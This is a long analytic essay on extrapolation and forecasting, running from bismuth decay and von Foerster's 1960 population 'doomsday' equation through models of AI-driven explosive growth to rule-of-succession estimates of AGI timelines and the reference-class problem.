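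A later experiment removed most of the remaining doubt. *First measurement of the partial widths of 209Bi decay* (Beeman, Biassoni and colleagues, 2011) reports about 2,199 decays in an 889-gram crystal over 374.6 hours, which gives a half-life of (2.01 ± 0.08) × 10¹⁹ years. The experiment also detected the roughly 1.2% of decays in which the new nucleus releases extra energy as a gamma ray, and the energy of the gamma ray fitted the decay of bismuth-209.

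Earlier experiments, in 1951 and 1952, relied on the same decay law but gave half-lives of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ years, about a hundred times too short, because the researchers misinterpreted tracks in photographic emulsion. Bad data can make an extrapolation wrong even when the facts that license it are sound. But here an error in the count changes the half-life only in proportion, unlike an error in a growth rate, which compounds over time.

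### When people change the pattern

The facts that license an inference about people or institutions are often less permanent. Reiss points out that we can't infer the weight of all gold coins from the weight of one. We could if one government had a worldwide monopoly on minting and produced a single kind of coin very reliably. But the inference would no longer be justified once the government lost its monopoly or changed the coin.

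In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a common way for this to happen, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the equations partly reflected how people had responded to the old policies. A new policy gives people reasons to act differently, so the fitted relation can change when the government tries to use it.

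The relation between inflation and unemployment is the best-known case. In data up to the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and many economists thought a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relation had held partly because workers and employers did not expect the inflation. Once they expected it, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

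A similar effect could mislead the engineer's city. Suppose 100 people normally register an electric bicycle each month, and the city offers a subsidy for one month only. Registrations rise to 250, but 120 of the extra 150 buyers had already planned to buy later in the year. If the city extrapolates from this trial, it will expect a permanent subsidy to add 150 registrations every month. The true figure may be closer to 30, because a permanent subsidy gives nobody a reason to hurry.

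Lucas proposed building predictions on facts that a policy change does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. These facts are more stable than the fitted relations, but they can still change over several decades. Publishing a forecast can also change behaviour. If the engineer warns that the charging network will fail, the city may strengthen it.

### The extrapolator's circle

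Researchers often study one case to learn about another that is harder to observe, as when they study animals to learn about people. To trust the result, they have to know that the two cases are alike in the relevant ways. But if finding that out requires knowing enough about the second case to answer the question directly, they don't need the first. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) discusses this problem, which is called the extrapolator's circle.

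Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how it arises when economists apply the results of an experiment elsewhere. Suppose researchers want to know how much extra schooling raises test scores, and suppose the effect also depends on supplementary teaching:

effect = b + g × (amount of supplementary teaching)

In the experiment, *b* is 2, *g* is 0.5 and pupils receive 4 hours of supplementary teaching, so the effect is 4 points. Where the government wants to apply the policy, pupils receive only 2 hours, so the adjusted effect is 3 points.

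The adjustment assumes that *b* and *g* are the same in both places. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary teaching helps pupils in the experiment, but elsewhere the pupils who need it lose confidence because others stigmatize them. If *g* is −0.5 there, the effect is only 1 point. Researchers could measure *g* by varying both kinds of teaching there, but then they would have measured the effect of schooling directly and would not need the first experiment.

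Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers trace how the cause works in the model case, then compare the two cases at late stages through which any effect must pass. He applies this to aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which can itself cause liver cancer. Comparing the late stages in animals and humans could help settle whether aflatoxin was responsible, even if researchers did not know the whole human mechanism.

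Khosrowi objects that this works only if the suspected cause has already acted in the target. Before a government tries a new policy, the late stages of the mechanism haven't happened there, so nobody can inspect them. He suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence as well as the statistics they prefer.

The circle is especially hard to escape in forecasts of the distant future, where the past is the model case and the future is the target. The engineer can't visit year 10 to check whether registrations still spread by persuasion, and if she could visit, she would count the bicycles and not need a forecast. To escape the circle, she needs facts that she can establish now and that also apply to year 10. Physicists have such facts about bismuth nuclei, but she has few about cyclists' habits.

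### A test for long extrapolations

Norton's theory and Steel's work suggest a practical test. A forecaster should name the mechanism that produces the pattern, then ask what would stop it and whether the new range contains any of those things.

| Extrapolation | Mechanism | What would stop it | Is that in the new range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bismuth-209 decays for 10¹⁹ years | Tunnelling at a constant rate | Anything that alters the nuclei, such as neutrons | No, if nothing disturbs the bismuth |
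| A skydiver keeps accelerating for a minute | Gravity | Air resistance | Yes, within seconds |
| Bicycle registrations double until year 10 | Owners persuade other people | A shortage of people left to persuade | Yes, if only 80,000 people will ever want one |

Often the obstacle to extrapolating far is a quantity that was too small to matter within the range of the data. Norton observes that an insect could not grow to human size, because its body would be too weak to support its weight and it could not get enough oxygen by diffusion. An insect ten times as long with the same proportions would weigh a thousand times as much, but the cross-section of its legs would be only a hundred times as large. Someone who had measured only small insects might never notice the problem.

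In other cases, people themselves remove the mechanism behind a trend. For a long time, growing food supplies allowed populations to grow faster, but then many families chose to have fewer children even though they could feed more.

Finding an obstacle in the new range is good evidence against an extrapolation. Finding none is weaker evidence for it, because a forecaster can only test for obstacles she has thought of, and it is especially weak when nobody understands the mechanism well.

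AI researchers face this difficulty even with existing systems. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Steel's book, Trott argues that many problems in research on large language models concern the limits of extrapolation. A forecaster of transformative AI also has to consider that companies and governments may respond to the trend she is extending by spending more or imposing restrictions.

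## Population and economic growth extended to infinity

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Yet the forecast was based on two thousand years of data and did well for three decades. Economists have since found a similar curve in the growth of world output, and some forecasters extend that curve to predict explosive economic growth this century.

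### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the growth rate of a population. In most species crowding lowers it, so fruit flies in a milk bottle follow a logistic curve. But people can communicate and cooperate, and the three proposed that a larger human population is better at overcoming the limits of its environment and so grows faster:

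growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here *N* is the population, and *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from data.

An infinite population at a finite date follows in a few steps, which are easiest when *k* is 1. The growth rate is then a₀ × N, so the population gains a₀ × N² people a year. Now consider the reciprocal, 1/N. When *N* rises by a small amount, 1/N falls by about that amount divided by N². The two factors of N² cancel, so 1/N falls by *a*₀ every year, however large the population is. A quantity that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero at some date *t*₀, and when 1/N is zero, *N* is infinite. For other values of *k* the result is

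N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where *K* is a constant that depends on *a*₀ and *k*.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. They then used least squares to find the three constants:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. On such a hyperbola, each extra billion people adds a little over half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate.

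The stated margin for doomsday was 5.5 years either way, too wide to identify a particular day. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes the choice of the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their forecast was a short extrapolation, which is true if we measure it in years. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and that in 1960 they needed to go only 4% beyond their last observation. But their formula uses the time left until doomsday, which they plotted on a logarithmic axis. On that axis the data run from about 2,000 years left to about 70, and zero is infinitely far away.

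Checking the mechanism would also have shown that births could not keep up with the curve. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity, which passes 5% a year in 2007 and 14% in 2020. Even countries with very high fertility have only about five births a year for every 100 people. The curve therefore had to fail by about 2007, even if every country reached that birth rate and nobody died. It also gives absurd results when extended backwards. The three calculated that the population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

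### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts that the formula was closer than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. A conference abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010) notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to its doomsday date. Population estimates fell below the formula's predictions in about 1995.

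*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence much earlier, in the late 1970s. The two dates are compatible if the earlier one describes the growth rate and the later one the total. Growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula required only about 1.6% that year. By 1980 it required 2.1%, and actual growth had fallen to about 1.8%, but the surplus from the 1960s and early 1970s kept the total above the curve for another fifteen years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right about the total, though the growth rate was already well below what the formula required.

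Many critics thought the paper absurd from the start. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961. According to IBTimes UK, some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears about population growth. Others objected that the equation had no proper model behind it, was suspiciously simple, and ignored the practical limits on how fast people can multiply. The replies defended the equation and did not concede that any of it was in fun. They appeared under all three authors' names, but the historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, found that von Foerster wrote them alone. Von Foerster answered one letter with a withering rebuttal and had to rewrite it when the editors told him the letter was a joke.

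The critics were right that the growth could not last, and von Foerster was right that a lack of food would not stop it. The global birth rate has fallen to less than half its 1960 level because contraception became easier to get, more women had schooling and paid work, and more families lived in cities. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In the 1960 equation, a larger population lives better and therefore grows faster, but in the twentieth century people who lived better chose to have fewer children.

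Von Foerster's paper was reasonable as a warning, because he recognized that people might change the pattern. The paper gives the date only on the condition that population keeps growing as it had for two millennia, and it ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family to slightly more than two children. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe in an infinite population.

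### Fitting the curve again

The data never fixed the date as firmly as a margin of 5.5 years suggests, because a larger exponent nearly offsets a later date over the period the data cover. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, notes that a doomsday near 2100 also fits reasonably well if *k* is 1.17. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fits the population before 2000 with a doomsday in about 2040. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that 2030, 2040 and 2050 each fit data up to 2000 with a slightly different exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14.

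Yakovenko, a physicist, repeated the exercise in 2025 with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. From 1700 to 2000 the points fall close to a line that would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date. But the points before 1700 follow a different curve. Until about 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential, with the population tripling about every 3,000 years. It then gradually accelerated on a path that would reach infinity in 3130. In about 1693 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

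This conflicts with the claim about Charlemagne. If Yakovenko's fit is right, a forecaster with perfect records up to 1700 would have missed von Foerster's date by about 1,100 years, because the steep part of the curve depends on an event that had not yet happened. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that the hyperbola fits best over the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that growth has followed a different pattern for the last six decades.

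After 2000 the points rise above Yakovenko's line, so 1/N never reaches zero. To describe this he borrowed a formula from physics for curves that approach a crossing and then turn away:

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²) / C

The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, where the formula is almost the same as the old hyperbola. Near 2030, it keeps 1/N positive, so the population stays finite. The population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

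The fit to the past is good, but the forecast already looks doubtful. Popular Science put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, above Yakovenko's predicted peak, though he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The decline Yakovenko predicts comes from the symmetry of his formula, and no fact about births or deaths requires the fall to mirror the rise. A fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 would require the population to shrink by more than 1% a year for three decades.

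### From people to output

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola. He assumed that for most of history, better technology soon led to more people rather than richer people, so population depended on the level of technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Since population depends on technology, the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation when *k* is 1.

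Kremer compared population growth with population size from one million BC to 1990 and found that the two rose together until recent decades. He also had evidence from regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached them. The order in about 1500 was as he expected, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This test covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the animals available to farmers, but it doesn't depend on estimates of how many people lived at each date.

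Kremer's theory can also account for the slowdown. In his model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones, so the feedback weakens once people are rich enough. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) models population and output together from the year 1 to 1973, about when growth in both began to slow.

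Robin Hanson, another economist, read the same history as a series of separate exponentials. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a few modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. Under industry it doubled every 6 to 15 years, depending on how he combined the modes. Each mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and takes over because it grows faster. Hanson noted that each of the two later modes had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode followed this pattern, output might double within days or weeks. He called this a weak suggestion, which is fair because the pattern rests on only two transitions.

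The most careful version of the single curve is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. Roodman included random shocks whose effects last, as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of technologies. In simplified form, the growth of world output *Y* over a short period is

growth = s × Y^B + shock

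Growth is exponential on average if *B* is zero, but if *B* is positive, the growth rate rises with output. With a *B* of 0.5, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples. Roodman estimated *B* from data going back to 10,000 BCE, found it clearly positive, and simulated many possible futures. In these simulations, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

He did not think output could become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady recent growth suggests. The model also fits recent decades poorly. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year since, although the economy is several times larger. Growth has been below the model's median for about fifty years. A few bad years would be ordinary shocks, but such a long run suggests that the equation stopped describing the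 economy at some point, as von Foerster's did when birth rates fell.

### Would AI restore the feedback?

Kremer's theory could explain the misfit. In the past, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Output still rises with ideas, but since the 1960s richer societies have not produced more people, which broke the feedback loop. AI that could do research might restore it, because a society can use its output to build computers and run more AI researchers on them. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander made this argument widely known in an essay (also available from the SSC Podcast, 2019), and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

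A small model shows what changes. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of workers, and let output be A × L. Economists usually assume that ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth of A = d × L / A^β

Here *d* is a constant, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole. With human workers, *L* grows at a rate *n* that does not depend on output, and the growth rate of *A* settles at n/β. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology then grows by only 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological growth slowly falls towards zero.

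Now suppose that AI systems can do every job, and that society spends a fixed share of output on building more of them. New workers per year are then proportional to A × L, so

growth of L = s × A

where *s* depends on how much society invests and what an AI worker costs. Better technology makes the workforce grow faster, and a larger workforce improves technology. On the path this economy settles into, *A* rises in proportion to L^(1/(1 + β)), and so does the growth rate. When β is 3, the growth rate doubles each time the workforce becomes 16 times larger. This is hyperbolic growth again, and it occurs for any β, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

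The model puts no limit on when the explosion comes. With a β of 3, output reaches infinity after 5/*g* years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. That is 167 years if *g* is 3% a year, but 25 years if AI workers are cheap enough to make the economy grow at 20% a year from the start. So the speed depends mostly on how quickly an investment in AI workers pays for more of them, and two thousand years of population data don't measure that.

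Tom Davidson developed the argument for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in world output and put its probability this century above 10%. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not warranted.

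*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more general equation with positive feedback. The derivation assumes that the feedback is weak, which stops being true as the population nears infinity. A hyperbola for the number of AI workers may likewise describe the early acceleration well but be useless near its end. Chips need energy and materials, and their makers need time to build factories, so a constraint that hardly matters at 5% growth could become the main limit at 50%.

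### Guesses about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the historical half of the case in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He objected first to the data. Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC, and many early figures are little more than guesses about how many people a given area of land could support. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau run from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC, so the population may have grown twentyfold or fallen by half over those five thousand years. If a curve is fitted to a single series of such figures, its stated error will be much too small.

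Garfinkel also doubted that one curve describes the whole of history. Growth was certainly faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, and probably faster after the spread of farming than before that. A hyperbola can fit these facts, but so can a few periods of roughly steady growth separated by transitions, as in Hanson's account. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether growth accelerated in proportion to the population within the farming era, and Garfinkel found only weak evidence that it did. Yakovenko's break at about 1700 partly supports him, because it shows that a single hyperbola fails even on the usual estimates. But Yakovenko's curve before the break also accelerates, so the break does not show that earlier growth was steady.

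These readings lead to different forecasts. If acceleration is a permanent feature of the economy, the last fifty years are an interruption and we should expect acceleration to resume. If history contains a few transitions with different causes, another one is possible, but past growth rates give little idea of when. Kremer's evidence from isolated regions still supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, which is enough for the argument about AI researchers. If Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, that argument can still hold, but it loses the support of a long historical trend.

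### Bottlenecks

The main objection from growth economics is that an economy needs many things, and having far more of some does not make up for a shortage of others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Farming became enormously more productive in the twentieth century, but people did not buy enormously more food, and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Growth then depended on things that were still hard to improve.

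Suppose output combines automated tasks, which begin as a share *a* of all tasks, with tasks that people do:

output = 1 / (a/M + (1 − a)/H)

*M* is the amount done of each automated task, *H* is the amount done of each human task, and both start at 1. If half the tasks are automated and *M* becomes infinite, output only doubles. If the people who did those tasks move to the remaining half, *H* also doubles and output is four times its original level. With *M* still infinite, if 90% of tasks are automated and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, output is 100 times its original level. These gains are large but finite, and output becomes infinite only when *a*, the automated share of tasks, reaches 1.

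The same reasoning applies to research. AI systems might write code and propose hypotheses at almost no cost, while a clinical trial still takes years because patients need that long to respond. The loop in the previous model produces explosive growth only if AI takes over nearly every essential task in both research and production, or if the remaining tasks are easy to do without. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are relevant, but they cover only one field, whose experiments run mostly on computers.

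Recent work differs mainly on how long the remaining tasks will take to automate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used US data to estimate how much past automation had contributed to growth, then used that estimate to project a future in which machines gradually take over more tasks. Growth accelerates, but the tasks not yet automated limit output, which is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The projection is itself an extrapolation because it assumes that automation will continue much as it has, and a sudden jump in what AI can do would fall outside its data.

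In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. In his model, the economy eventually automates every task that would hold growth back, and people keep only work that growth does not depend on. Output then grows in line with computing power. Whether this growth is explosive depends on how fast the economy can build computers, so chips and energy limit growth instead of human labour.

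Restrepo and Davidson ask what would happen once AI can replace human workers, but their arguments don't predict when that will be. Roodman's model produces a date, 2047, using only past output, so the same output figures would produce the same date even if nobody were working on AI.

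## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Forecasters can also consider the effort people have put into AI, which Roodman's model leaves out. Researchers have been trying to build machines with human-level abilities since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2025, so a forecaster can ask what 70 years of failure imply about the next ten. Simple statistical rules estimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet, but each requires an assumption that can't be derived from the record of failures.

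### The rule of succession

Laplace, who worked on the problem of urns and balls, also asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The share of successes is 100%, but nobody should be certain after seeing three sunrises. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and gave every value of *p* between 0 and 1 the same prior probability. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

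(s + 1) / (n + 2)

We can derive this rule of succession without calculus. Suppose we mark *p* at a random point on a line from 0 to 1. For each trial, we mark another random point and count a success if it falls to the left of *p*, which happens with probability *p*. After *n* trials there are n + 1 points on the line, including *p* itself, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. We know the order of the points but not their positions, and we chose them all in the same way, so the next point is equally likely to fall in any gap. After *s* successes, *s* points lie to the left of *p*, and so do s + 1 of the gaps. The next trial therefore succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

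After three sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 probability of another. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule assumes that a person knows only this record, and Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what produces the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it.

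Bertrand Russell's chicken, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), is in that position. A man feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. After he has fed it for 98 days, the rule gives a 99% chance that he will feed it the next day. The figure rises with every meal, so it is highest on the morning he kills the chicken. The rule assumes that the chance is the same every day, but a farmer fattens a chicken to kill it, so each meal brings its death closer, which the chicken could see only if it knew something about farming.

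For an event that has never happened, *s* is 0 and the rule gives 1/(n + 2). Statisticians who don't want to choose a prior often calculate an upper bound instead. If an event has chance *p* in each trial, the probability that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1%.

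For 70 years without human-level AI, the bound is about 4.2% a year, or 35% over ten years. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no chance to about a one-in-three chance in the next decade.

### Seventy failed trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. He called the probabilities this person should assign to AGI "semi-informative priors" because they use some evidence about how hard such projects are but none about the details of AI.

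He found that Laplace's rule is a poor starting point. It gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, so with one-year trials it would have implied in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Anyone who knows about research would expect such an ambitious project to take more than a year, but the rule makes no use of that knowledge.

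Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. If it is 1/N, then after *n* failures the chance in the next trial is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. To find the chance of success within the next *m* trials, we multiply the chances of failing in each and subtract the product from 1. Nearly everything in the product cancels, which leaves

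m / (N + n + m − 1)

With 70 failures, from 1956 to 2025, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(N + 79).

| Chance in the first year | Chance of success within 70 years, as seen in 1956 | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 1/370 | 2.6% |

Someone who began with 1/2 should be very surprised by the failures and greatly lower their estimate, while someone who began with 1/300 would learn little because they expected failure for a long time. The second person's ten-year estimate would have been 3.2% in 1956 and would still be 2.6% after 70 failures. A very low estimate today therefore depends on having a 1956 starting estimate that AGI would probably take centuries, because decades of failed attempts are not enough to justify it on their own.

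This makes the first-trial chance the most important input, and Davidson estimated it from reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency a forecaster applies to a new case. One of his classes was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he suggested a cautious 1/300 as well as an optimistic 1/50. Another class was inventions that transformed work and society, which gave an upper limit of 1/130 if there have been two. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He thought all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

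### Counting researchers and computers

A calendar year may be a poor unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. If that total grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, and set the chance of success on the first trial so that a field growing at this rate would get the same forecast as before. He put AI's growth at 11%, which gives it about two and a half times as many trials a year.

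The 70 years since 1956 then contain as many trials as 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as many as 25. If the first-trial chance is equivalent to 1/300 a year, the ten-year estimate rises from 2.6% to about 5%. As long as the growth is steady, the estimate stays below 10/80, or 12.5%, however many trials there are in a year, because faster growth multiplies the past failures as well as the future attempts.

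A trial can also be an increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system to date. Davidson estimated that computing became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020 and would become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. He estimated that spending on the largest system would rise by then from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. The table gives his estimates, published in 2021, of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The central estimate for computing power also draws on speculative comparisons with the human brain.

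| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that serious attempts began only in about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. This later start removes most of the failures. Counting from 5000 BC instead, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, would add nearly 7,000 failed years, but technology advanced very slowly for most of them. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the added years amounted to only 139 to 220 modern years.

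He combined the three ways of counting, gave a 10% prior probability to AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8% for the chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For AGI by 2100 he gave 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He also calculated that if there was no AGI by the end of 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

One objection is that research doesn't consist of trials with a constant chance of success. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), called the framework useless because there was no clear-cut first trial. Davidson accepts that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic. He tested the assumption against a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes early success almost impossible. When he matched the two models on the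 chance of success within 100 years, their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of about two after the first 50 years. But the multi-step model also assumed no knowledge of how many steps were left.

The framework's main limitation is that the person in isolation doesn't know whether today's AI systems can barely recognize a face or can do most of a programmer's job. In 2021, when the best systems were far from AGI, Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high. As AI improves, it could make them too low. His estimates are a starting point that still needs to be adjusted for most of the evidence about AI.

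### Is the claim too wild?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimates the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Many people think a forecast of transformative AI this century needs extraordinarily strong evidence. Karnofsky thought so too at first, but then argued against this view. He thinks that people who call such a claim too wild usually have a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem unlikely. For instance, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who expects to do so needs strong evidence. He therefore looked for simple comparisons that count against his own claim.

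The least favorable prior is for his further claim that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity lasts about as long as it already has, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior that this one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below one in ten million.

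Karnofsky replied that this century should not be treated as a randomly chosen one. If our descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we live near the beginning, when a civilization might first spread beyond its planet. If there is a 10% chance that this happens within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. He conceded that this was still about 100 times lower than his own figure, but saw other signs that our time is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI research is less than a century old.

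Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to move from one probability to another. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies these odds by the number of times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that is about 176 times more likely if the claim is true. Karnofsky reports Davidson's central estimate for 2060 as 13%, and raising that to 50% takes evidence that is only about 7 times more likely. This is why Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof on forecasts of transformative AI is not enormous.

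The calculation is right, but how much evidence the claim needs depends on which comparison we start from. The claim that this is the most important century looks absurd if we treat this century as one of 100,000, but ordinary if we treat it as one of the first centuries of computing. Karnofsky gives good reasons for the second comparison, though they depend on knowing a lot about history. He also distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to deny it. That is a good reason not to dismiss a claim because it sounds grand, but it isn't evidence that we live in that century.

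### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, which usually have different frequencies, and this creates the reference-class problem. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from drivers in the same city, of the same age or with the same kind of car. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) suggests that such choices might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for political events. The paper quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the eurozone, which in 2015 would have been the first exit by any country. A forecaster could count it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

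They argue that the problem becomes hopeless for the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

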